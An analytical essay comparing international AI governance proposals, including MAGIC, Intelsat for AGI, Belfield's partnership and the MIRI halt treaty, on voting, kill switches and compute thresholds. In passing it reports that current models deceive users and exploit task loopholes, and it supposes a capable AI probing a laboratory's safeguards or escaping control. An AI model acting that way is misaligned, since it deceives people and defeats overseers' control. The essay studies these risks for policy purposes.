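The treaty also expands the list of major decisions to include the choice of contractor, amendments to the treaty and enforcement of its terms. This would normally protect smaller members, but a United States with two-thirds of the votes could amend the treaty by itself. Because it would always have more than a third of the votes, it could also block enforcement against itself.

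Neither list includes starting, slowing or stopping a training run. The treaty does require a responsible scaling policy, approved by two-thirds of the votes, and members could use it to set conditions for a pause. Without such conditions, pausing would be an ordinary decision, so the United States would control it, even though the ability to pause is the justification for the monopoly. The treaty also does not specify whether a model used only inside the project counts as deployed. During an intelligence explosion, the most important use of a new model would probably be research inside the project, perhaps months before anyone asked the members to approve its release.

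The two versions differ as much on exclusivity. In the summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project, which makes the project an exclusive developer. The treaty instead lets members train above a compute threshold, initially 10²⁷ FLOP, if the project approves and can verify that they are not giving the model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". The project would then license members' training as well as run its own very large laboratory, and its monopoly would cover only AI that can do much of the work of AI researchers.

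Industry would probably accept the narrower monopoly more readily, since companies could still train large models for medicine or engineering. It would also give the United States more power, because approving outside training runs is not on the list of major decisions. Washington could use its simple majority to license American companies and refuse everyone else, or to change the compute threshold, neither of which it could do under the summary's complete ban.

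### Kill switches and split keys

A government with the project's data centres on its soil could ignore a vote it lost, so MacAskill proposes putting half of them in the United States and half in other founding countries. All of them would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. These measures are meant to guard against the United States seizing the data centres once AGI exists.

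Forethought's article does not specify whether one leader could use the switches alone. If so, any of the nine governments could shut down the project, as could a hacker who breached the one with the weakest security. If all nine had to agree, the United States could veto the use of switches meant to restrain it. Requiring perhaps four founders to agree would be a sensible compromise, and would match the number that can block a major decision under the summary's rules.

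MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions an alternative, suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This is easier to accept because it gives each founder less leverage. A founder with a twentieth of the chips could threaten to remove only a twentieth of the project's computing power.

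He would also encrypt the model weights and divide them, or the means of unlocking them, among the founders, so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. One method he suggests is Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one holder alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

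To require six founders out of nine, the project would replace the line with a curve:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret, in practice the key that decrypts the weights, and the five other coefficients are random numbers. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points determine all six unknowns, including s. With five points, every value of s remains possible. (Working versions use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock face, so that five holders learn nothing at all.)

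The method would protect a stored model well, but a running model much less. The project has to decrypt the weights whenever it trains or runs the model, because chips need readable weights to do the calculations. Once six founders had unlocked a model for everyday use, an unencrypted copy would be in an American data centre, where MacAskill fears a seizure. Specialised hardware can keep decrypted data inside the processor, but here it would have to withstand a government with physical possession of the chips and unlimited time. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only if this proves technically feasible.

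Neither device appears in the draft treaty. If governments signed it as written, the other eight founders would have 15% of the equity and no reliable way to stop a determined United States, apart from whatever they could do with the data centres on their own territory.

### Would the United States agree?

MacAskill thinks the United States might accept limits on its power in return for money, foreign talent and priority access to the most advanced chips. The other founders could also threaten to act against it. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips, several countries could threaten to bar their citizens from working on American projects, and a group of them could threaten to start a rival, as European governments did with Airbus. He concedes that such threats are "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but expects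 governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and fear losing all influence over it.

The satellite precedent supports the first half of this argument better than the second. The United States could have built the network alone, but it committed to a joint one without consulting its allies. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their soil. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. Forethought argues that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. That is true of chips, but the United States shared control of Intelsat for its own reasons.

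Intelsat also had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, and its interim agreements ruled out separate regional systems. Armed forces, however, set up their own satellites. An AI monopoly with the same exception would not cover military programmes, which are the ones other governments fear most.

### Belfield's allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a less formal public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and Western technology companies. It is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, a US-led project in which several allies paid part of the cost and received access according to their contribution. Belfield notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

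Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the allies and companies. They would have no votes, but they could negotiate terms before joining and withdraw if they disliked the results. The threat to withdraw is strongest while the partnership still needs their money and chips. An ally that withdrew after the partnership had built AGI would lose its access and might not slow the project.

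The partnership would grow in five phases. In the first phase, governments would agree on a pilot project and commit to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance, since other customers will already have ordered the current generation. Taiwan would be a member from the start. In the second, the partnership would build a computing cluster and train a frontier model, with risk assessments and testing throughout.

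Users in member countries could use this model through the partnership's own servers, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies. Belfield compares the licensed option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to inspected power stations. The comparison understates the risk, because a licensee could copy the weights, whereas a power station uses up its fuel.

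If the pilot goes well, the third phase repeats it on a larger scale with each generation of chips, roughly every one or two years. Members can stop paying at any of these points, so they don't have to commit the full cost upfront. Belfield borrows this staged approach from CERN, which has built progressively larger accelerators.

Until the fourth phase, "fold in remaining projects", the partnership is only one of several frontier developers. It then moves towards exclusivity through chip sales. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a specified period. Belfield says private developers would not be banned. Companies could join, train smaller models, or build products on the partnership's models. The partnership would pass its older chips on to licensed users when it bought new ones.

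The partnership would therefore become exclusive in practice, though not in law, when chipmakers stopped selling the newest generation of chips to anyone else. A company with a large stock of older chips could still legally link more of them together and run them for longer, and better algorithms would help it too. The monopoly would last only as long as the newest chips gave the partnership a lead that others could not make up in these ways. Belfield acknowledges that his plans depend on capability continuing to come mainly from compute.

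Belfield also assumes that frontier training will become too expensive for all but the richest companies, and that this will make companies willing to join. Large technology companies have greatly increased their spending on data centres since he wrote, so cost alone now seems less likely to make them join. Refusing to sell them chips might, but that would be close to the compulsion the partnership is meant to avoid. He prefers a partnership to nationalisation partly because he expects unwilling companies to go to court.

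Belfield disagrees with MacAskill about where to put the cluster. He would probably put it in the United States, under American security, because spreading it across countries makes it slower and harder to protect. He cites an experiment in which a small language model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when its developers spread the work out. MacAskill accepts some of these drawbacks so that other governments physically hold half of the machines, whereas under Belfield's plan the allies would have no machines to switch off.

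Belfield uses his own judgement to rank private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. His high mark for peacefulness seems generous, since China would stay outside and the partnership would extend the chip controls that already hold China back. The fifth phase is meant to reassure such rivals through inspections and shared information about training runs. Belfield thinks admitting them as members would carry too great a risk of espionage.

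### A compute monopoly that states can switch off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). The IOCCR would concentrate more power than either plan, but more states would have the means to stop it. It would gather most of the world's frontier computing, for both training and running models, into a few monitored sites, beginning with existing data centres. AI research above a compute limit would be legal only at these sites, and the limit would fall as algorithms improved.

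The organisation would begin with a strong executive, modelled on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which governed coal and steel in six countries from 1952. A parliament could dismiss the executive. Member states would restrict the organisation's own use of advanced AI to purposes such as safety research and defence, and a large minority of members could pause AI progress against the executive's wishes.

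Members could also enforce a halt physically. If about 30% of them agreed (the scheme's illustrative figure), they could trigger remote off-switches at the computing sites. If that failed, a state with suitable weapons could attack the data centres, which the organisation would deliberately build far from cities. The scheme treats such an attack as a last resort, in case someone captured the organisation or a host country seized the machines.

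The off-switch would do more for small countries than anything in MacAskill's plan or Belfield's, because its use would depend on how many members agreed rather than how much money they had put in. Using it would also be very disruptive, because the same sites would run the AI systems that members' businesses and public services relied on. A group that shut the sites down to stop a dangerous project would interrupt its own services as well as those of other members. The missile option would be open only to countries that have long-range missiles and are willing to fire on a site where other members' staff work. If the host were a nuclear power, those countries might hesitate until an attack could no longer achieve anything.

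## Why one developer would be exempt from the ban

Under a plan such as MAGIC, governments would ban the most advanced AI work as too dangerous, but found one organisation that is allowed to do it. This exemption needs its own justification. Hausenloy and colleagues do not set one out step by step, but their proposal depends on four claims. The first is that frontier development is too dangerous to leave to anyone who can afford it. The second is that somebody must still do some of it, either to learn how to make AI safe or to obtain its benefits. The third is that one closely supervised organisation can do this work at an acceptable risk. The fourth is that governments will keep to a ban for longer if they share in a lawful project.

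The case for the ban depends only on the claim about danger, but the case for the exemption also depends on the claim about acceptable risk, because no scientific or diplomatic benefit would justify a laboratory that was likely to cause the disaster the ban is meant to prevent. The exemption could still be justified if only one of the claims about scientific and diplomatic benefits were true. For example, a laboratory that discovered little might still be worth having if it kept governments in the treaty.

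People who want a complete ban and people who want an exempt laboratory agree about the danger. The evidence for it is mostly expert opinion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The paper also points to current models that deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. This behaviour shows that today's training methods are unreliable, but not that a catastrophe will follow. Someone who preferred to license several companies could accept all of this evidence.

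### Does it matter who builds it?

Supporters of a complete ban object that the reason for the ban also applies to the exempt developer. The ban is proposed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and founding an international laboratory would not change that. In their view, a system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous whether a company, an army or a treaty organisation had built it.

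They also see a dilemma in choosing the threshold. If governments set it so low that exceeding it is certainly harmless, each will want to exceed it for its own important projects. If they set it at the point where exceeding it might cause harm, the exempt laboratory cannot be sure that its own work above the threshold is harmless.

The objection that AI is equally dangerous whoever develops it holds for only some risks. A laboratory with no competitors can spend a year checking a result, and one with good security is less likely to have a model stolen. Governments confine work on the most dangerous pathogens to a few high-containment laboratories for similar reasons. But a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a virus, might look for mistakes in the laboratory's procedures. An international staff would have little advantage over a careful company against that risk.

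Governments would not know exactly where the danger starts, so they would set the threshold with a safety margin, which weakens the dilemma. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the level at which they expect danger. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. An exempt laboratory could study systems of that size without building anything more capable than companies already had. MAGIC would begin its research with such systems, so it would face the dilemma only when it tried to build more capable ones.

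MAGIC would advance in stages and stop whenever its staff could not prove a system safe. This requires tests that the staff can trust. Criticizing the companies' own safety policies, Miotti writes that nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities or reliable tests for the known ones, and that some abilities come to light only after millions of people have used a model. MAGIC would start with the same tests. Its staff would also have to approve each training run before seeing the result, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do. Smaller steps make a bad surprise less likely, but the laboratory would still have to take the risk of training a system to learn what it can do.

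MAGIC's vetting of what it releases is a good defence against misuse by outsiders, but it does not protect against a system that becomes dangerous during training. Defenders of the exemption therefore have to show that the people supervising each training run would recognise the danger in time. So far they have only a plan for finding out whether supervisors could do this.

### The MIRI agreement: a halt with no exclusive developer

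Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Their paper, which they presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, contains a complete draft treaty with commentary. The paper is the most detailed proposal for a ban without an exclusive developer. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

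The treaty would stop all training above its compute limit and set a lower limit on further training of existing models. It would also restrict research that lets people get around those limits, including better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and faster AI chips. Members would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended, much as the 1946 plan treated unlicensed uranium mines.

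Much ordinary use of AI would continue. Companies could keep their chips in monitored data centres and use them to run existing models such as ChatGPT. Anyone could train small models freely. To train medium-sized ones, developers would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

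The agreement would be governed by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. They would decide by consensus, and each could veto the work of the technical body that sets the detailed rules. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The two governments would therefore decide when the world could resume building more capable AI, and either could refuse indefinitely.

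Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for resuming. They want alignment researchers to have solved problems for years and to agree on which methods work, and they want strong controls on misuse. They would also let world leaders require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft's articles on amendment and duration contain none of these conditions, so the Council could apply, change or ignore them.

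Another of their conditions is "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". So they might eventually accept something like MAGIC, but only after researchers had largely solved the safety problem. Hausenloy and colleagues instead propose founding the laboratory first and having it look for the solution.

Even before then, the technical body could grant exemptions from the halt for training above the limit, under its supervision, for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Its director-general would have to judge each activity safe, and either Council member could block the exemption. This provision is sensible, but part of the complaint against MAGIC also applies to the MIRI agreement, since somebody must still judge in advance that a very large training run will be harmless. The MIRI agreement has the advantage that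 the official making this judgement would not run the laboratory that wanted to proceed.

### Can safety research do without the frontier?

The first benefits promised from MAGIC do little to justify an exemption, because they would come from narrow scientific systems. Companies could build most of these under either MAGIC or the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. Only general-purpose systems would need an exempt developer. Scher and colleagues admit that their halt would give up some valuable AI, but they consider that less serious than the risk of extinction.

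A better argument for the exemption is that one developer could gain safety knowledge from advanced systems. Under the MIRI agreement, alignment researchers would have to establish their record mainly with existing models and small new ones. But Scher and colleagues also expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, years of success with weaker systems would give limited assurance about stronger ones. The Council would then have to keep the halt forever or end it without strong evidence that stronger systems would be safe. Hausenloy and colleagues could reply that this is why one careful laboratory should approach those systems slowly. But the same prediction implies that humanity might not survive the laboratory's first serious mistake.

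This is the hardest disagreement between the two plans, and researchers can investigate part of it now. They can develop a safety method on small models and test whether it still works on the largest existing ones. If methods usually carry over, that would support the halt, because researchers could learn what they need below the limit. If methods often fail as models grow, there is more reason to let an exempt laboratory study larger models, but it is also harder to believe the laboratory's promise that the risk would be acceptable.

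An exempt laboratory could also weaken the ban that protects it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. MAGIC's work might well reduce it further, and any leak would help secret projects elsewhere. Under the MIRI agreement, officials would either prohibit this kind of research or allow it under monitoring, whereas MAGIC would do the research and rely on secrecy.

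### Would a shared project make the ban last?

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that the promise of shared benefits would persuade states to join. A common extension is that a ban offering nothing would collapse. There is some logic to this, since a country gets the safety of a worldwide halt whether or not it takes part, and so may be tempted to let others bear the burden. A share in the only lawful laboratory would give it something to lose by cheating. But nobody has tested the claim for AI, and it does not apply well to the MIRI agreement, under which only members could own or make AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

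The best comparison is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both Miotti and Scher and colleagues used as a model for their draft treaties. It gives its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, but not a joint weapons laboratory. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, so a ban can last for decades if it offers members something of value other than a joint laboratory. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built by a country outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so for them even the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record would not be good enough.

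A shared laboratory might not have done better with those four countries. It might have given them more to lose, but it would also have trained their scientists. A government that left MAGIC could take home people who knew the latest methods. MAGIC's staff would sign non-compete agreements, but their own government would be unlikely to enforce these if it wanted them to start a rival project. The exemption would therefore help preserve the ban only if the attraction of membership outweighed this risk, and if access to chips and existing AI would not be attractive enough by itself.

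### Licences and Open Global Investment

Others object to the exemption because they think governments could supervise several developers. Under a licensing system, each company would need approval before a large training run, and inspectors could stop the run if something went wrong. Miotti already wants companies just below his compute cap to provide evidence of safety before they proceed. Governments could apply the same rule above the cap instead of giving one laboratory a monopoly.

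Licensing several companies would achieve more than supporters of a monopoly tend to admit. If every licence required the safer designs that Hausenloy and colleagues favour, no licensed company could gain an advantage by using a black box. Several laboratories would also try more approaches, which Hausenloy and colleagues concede would probably speed up safety research. But there would be more sites to guard, and the companies would still compete to reach the limit the regulator set. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because regulators do not know how to align advanced AI either. That objection is of little help to MAGIC's defenders, because it applies equally to MAGIC's own supervisors.

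The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave more of the development to companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government regulation and sell shares to investors worldwide. He describes this as close to the present arrangement and says he doesn't have very high conviction in it. In his main example, an American company sells shares to the public and to foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The US government promises not to nationalise the company, but can still block unsafe products or halt development until the company meets safety standards.

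Bostrom hopes that wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a reason to protect the company from seizure, and would give rival states an alternative to racing. He trusts property law, which courts have long applied, more than an institution that governments would have to invent in a hurry. He concedes that a United Nations project might include more people, but doubts that today's powerful governments and investors would support one. Such a project could also be slow, and it would have to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. He notes that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project today. That is a fair warning to MAGIC's supporters, but it has little bearing on Intelsat for AGI, which would hire an existing company.

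Investors would not necessarily get control along with their profits. As an illustration, Bostrom describes three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely, but how much oversight a foreign government gained from its shares would depend on the company's charter.

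He also argues that his model would be fairer than a nationalised American project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He guesses that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92, and calculates that a project owned only by Americans would score about 0.96, even if they all had equal stakes. This is a reason to prefer his model to nationalisation, but not to an international developer that divides benefits among all its members.

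Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If there were one, governments could give it a private monopoly by denying chips to its rivals. If there were several, he accepts that one might sell a harmful product that another had held back. In both versions, the host government would provide most of the safety oversight, so other countries would depend on Washington to stop a dangerous project. Bostrom's case therefore depends on ordinary regulation being strong enough. His own protections could weaken that regulation, because the more pension funds and governments owned shares in the company, the more powerful opponents a regulator would face when trying to shut it down.

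## Drawing the boundary by training compute

Most of the proposals define the reserved frontier by training compute. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI system can do, but a developer cannot measure that until training is over.

Engineers choose the number of weights and the amount of data before a training run begins, and these largely determine how much compute it uses, so a developer is unlikely to exceed a limit by accident. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips.

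It is harder to show that compute measures danger. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, and a company can use them to forecast a large model's error from small experiments. But nobody knows how to convert a given error into, say, the ability to do AI research, and MIRI notes that the laws assume fixed algorithms and data. Compute is even less reliable for comparing models from different companies. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Compute is a rough guide to capability, and its main merit is that a regulator can act on it in time.

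### The proposed limits

In October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outside MAGIC, a limit they thought appropriate for the frontier models of the time. Miotti chose the same limit in *Taking control*, describing it as "around the size of ChatGPT". Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had taken an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. Only MAGIC would therefore have been allowed to train the kind of model that OpenAI was already selling.

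Miotti argues that better hardware has driven much of AI's progress, that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, and that prominent developers expected AGI within a few years. He adds that most AI work needs far less than 10²⁴ FLOP. These are reasons to set a low limit, but not to choose 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵.

MIRI would also ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it admits more openly that the limit is a guess. Its researchers say nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and compare this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. They set the limit below the compute used to train two capable models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

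Part of that margin allows for delay, since MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one or two years after it was drafted. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then be equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old methods. That is roughly the scale of the two models it was meant to stay below. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, still gives the original numbers.

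Developers need approval and monitoring once training reaches MIRI's second limit, 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips running at full rated speed would take about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist is unlikely to do so by mistake. Scher and colleagues say that models trained with this much compute have so far appeared innocuous.

The 2026 draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI sets its threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than the thresholds for the bans in the MAGIC and MIRI proposals. Forethought gives no calculation for the figure, though a higher threshold fits the treaty's narrower monopoly. Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* also uses 10²⁷ FLOP, but as an outright limit.

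Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The model's developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size.

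| Training FLOP | Source of the line | Effect above the line | Models known or estimated to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti's draft treaty | Developer must show safeguards | All those below |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | All those below |
| 10²⁴ | MAGIC, *Taking control*, Miotti's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | Ban | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Legal duties | GPT-4 |
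| 10²⁶ | California and New York | Legal duties | Grok 3, Grok 4 |
| 10²⁷ | Intelsat for AGI | Approval, with a check that the model cannot automate AI research | None known |

The estimates for the largest models come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its records above 10²⁶ FLOP. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half the Intelsat limit.

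A developer may have trained a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without disclosing it. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer would have passed 10²⁷ about five months after Grok 4's release in July 2025. But Epoch AI can count only publicly known models, and companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. Even for 2023, it had compute estimates for only 44 of 70 notable base models. The leading models of 2026 are very probably over the 10²⁴ limit, but outsiders cannot say with confidence which of them, if any, exceed 10²⁷.

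### A ban above a zone of regulation

Most of these plans have a second, lower threshold. In Miotti's *Taking control*, the ban begins at the moratorium threshold, and the lower line is called the danger threshold. Between the two, a company may proceed if it convinces a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. MAGIC does not regulate development below the danger threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues describe much the same arrangement, with a "Horizon Threshold" for the ban and a "Frontier Threshold" for reporting and audits by national authorities.

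The middle zone is useful because the upper line is a guess. If models just below that line turn out to be more dangerous than expected, regulators can refuse permission without waiting for a treaty change. They also see new methods in use, which helps them judge where the ban should start.

*Taking control* gives no number for the danger threshold, and the MAGIC paper gives none for its equivalent. Without a number, a company cannot tell whether it needs a regulator's permission. Miotti's companion treaty of 2023 gives one, 10²¹ FLOP, but it seems too low. One H100 could do that much useful computation in about a month, so a university group with a single such chip might have to commission a risk assessment. That is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that most AI development would continue as usual. MIRI's monitoring limit is easier to defend because it is ten times higher.

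The treaty also has a drafting mistake that would matter more than the choice of threshold. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, which are stored with 32 binary digits. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process, so the treaty, read literally, would count very little of a modern training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer uses, whichever is higher.

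### How better algorithms erode the limit

Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and efficiency rises r-fold each year, then after t years it takes:

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

Suppose a capability now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the Intelsat limit. After three years, it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if training efficiency improved threefold each year, or about 4.6 × 10²⁴ if it improved sixfold. The second figure is less than 1.2 times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. At that rate, a developer could use less than a two-hundredth of the permitted compute to build what the treaty was meant to reserve.

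The same formula gives the time before a banned capability fits under a limit. The thousandfold gap between the Intelsat and MAGIC limits corresponds to a little over six years at the threefold rate and just under four at the sixfold rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used twenty times the training compute that MAGIC would allow. At the threefold rate, an equally capable model would have fitted under the limit by about the end of 2025, even if the law had stayed the same and everyone had complied with it.

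The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 14 months, or an annual improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. After three years, a capability that first required 10²⁷ FLOP could therefore require between about 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI reports a "much faster" trend in newer data but gives no number, so the sixfold rate is best read as an illustration of faster progress.

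DeepSeek-V3 suggests that a threefold annual improvement is not too high an estimate. Released in December 2024, it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seventh of GPT-4's estimated total 21 months earlier. At a threefold annual improvement, a model as good as GPT-4 would need almost exactly that much compute. But Scher and colleagues still counted V3 as near the state of the art in August 2025, which makes it a better model than the 2023 version of GPT-4. One pair of models is weak evidence, particularly because a newer model may have learned from an older one's output.

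Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who lowered the limit by a third, or even two-thirds, every year would be unprepared for another such invention.

Training efficiency might not keep improving at its past rate under a ban. Companies limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would have a stronger reason to use compute efficiently. But Transformer reports that companies find better training methods by running experiments that use a lot of compute, and a ban might leave them with less compute for this. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to slow these efficiency gains, which weaken the limit over time. The MAGIC proposal has no comparable ban on outside research, so its limit would probably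 have to fall faster.

### What a count of training FLOP misses

Companies used to put nearly all of a model's compute into pre-training, in which it learns to predict text. They now follow this with more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software strengthens the patterns that led to good answers. A legal definition can count this extra compute, as California's does. Scher and colleagues also count it, along with the compute used for fine-tuning and for training systems by having them play against themselves.

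A regulator who treats all FLOP alike will underestimate the effect of some small additions to training compute. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, which produced a much better reasoner. Estimates of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1 suggest that the further training accounted for a minority of R1's total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training of this kind can yield large improvements from little compute.

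A larger omission is inference, the computation a model does when somebody uses it. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem a thousand times and pick the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model does enough inference. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction would take a model from California's threshold down to MAGIC's. The legal regimes that the paper compares impose duties based on training compute but none based on inference.

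*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes measuring training and inference compute together by adding their logarithms, with a weight on each. If the weights were equal, a model with a hundredth of the training compute could make up the difference with a hundred times the inference compute. This measure would be hard to use as a legal limit because a developer knows the training total before releasing a model, but users decide later how long to run it. *Keep the Future Human* instead suggests a separate limit on inference of 10²⁰ operations a second, about the full rated speed of 100,000 H100s. That would stop enormous deployments but still allow a determined user to run a great deal of inference.

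Scher and colleagues leave inference on existing models largely unrestricted, because controlling it would be more invasive. They rely on the ban starting before anyone has trained a system that is dangerous to run. If governments started too late, they would have to control inference as well as training.

Distillation is another way to get around a limit on training compute. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. If only the small model's own training run counts, a developer can use 10²⁴ FLOP to get much of the ability that took someone else 10²⁶ FLOP to create. Regulators could add the large model's compute to the small one's total, but that rule could cover almost every new language model. Text written by AI is now all over the internet, so almost any new model has learned something from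 GPT-4 or its successors. A narrower rule covering deliberate use of a larger model's output seems workable, though inspectors would need to see the training data.

A developer could also split a run among many sites. This need not change the run's legal status, since the total compute is the same wherever the chips are, but it could hide the run. MIRI would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and calculates that one such group would need 730 days at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred groups would need about a week if there were no delays. In the experiment that Belfield cites, splitting made training up to 2.3 times slower, and at that rate the hundred groups would need 17 days. MIRI's rules count groups that are networked for the same job as one cluster, but somebody would have to discover the connection. Reinforcement learning may make splitting a run easier, because the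 separate machines need to exchange updates less often.

### Models that already exceed the limit

A limit on new training does not cover existing models that were trained with more compute than it allows. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models, partly because companies have published the weights of many of them and governments could not recover every copy. They would ban further training of an existing model if it used more than 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for training a new one.

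That lower limit applies to each run, and the draft does not say whether successive runs on the same model are added together. A developer might improve an old model through many runs of just under 10²² FLOP, none of which would need approval. The limit should apply to the total compute used to train a model since the agreement took effect.

Miotti's treaty goes much further, requiring governments to prohibit possessing and using systems above the moratorium threshold as well as developing them. Read literally, the treaty would have made GPT-4 illegal on the day it took effect. Today it would also apply to anyone with a copy of DeepSeek-R1. The MAGIC paper avoids this problem by banning only training runs, but it lets everyone keep models at least as capable as the ones it forbids them to train.

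### Who may lower the limit

All the proposals treat changes to the limit as necessary, but they give the decision to different bodies. *Taking control* leaves it to MAGIC. Under Miotti's treaty, governments would meet at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, until they create an agency that can adjust both thresholds. At the threefold rate, a limit set correctly at one annual meeting would be three times too high by the next. Governments would have to set it at a third of the level they thought safe, or allow changes between meetings.

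MIRI's agreement allows faster changes. The director-general of its technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. At the threefold annual rate, ordinary progress would make a limit only about 10% too high after a month. The emergency power is therefore more useful for responding to a sudden discovery like the transformer than to gradual progress, which the Council could handle with a scheduled annual reduction.

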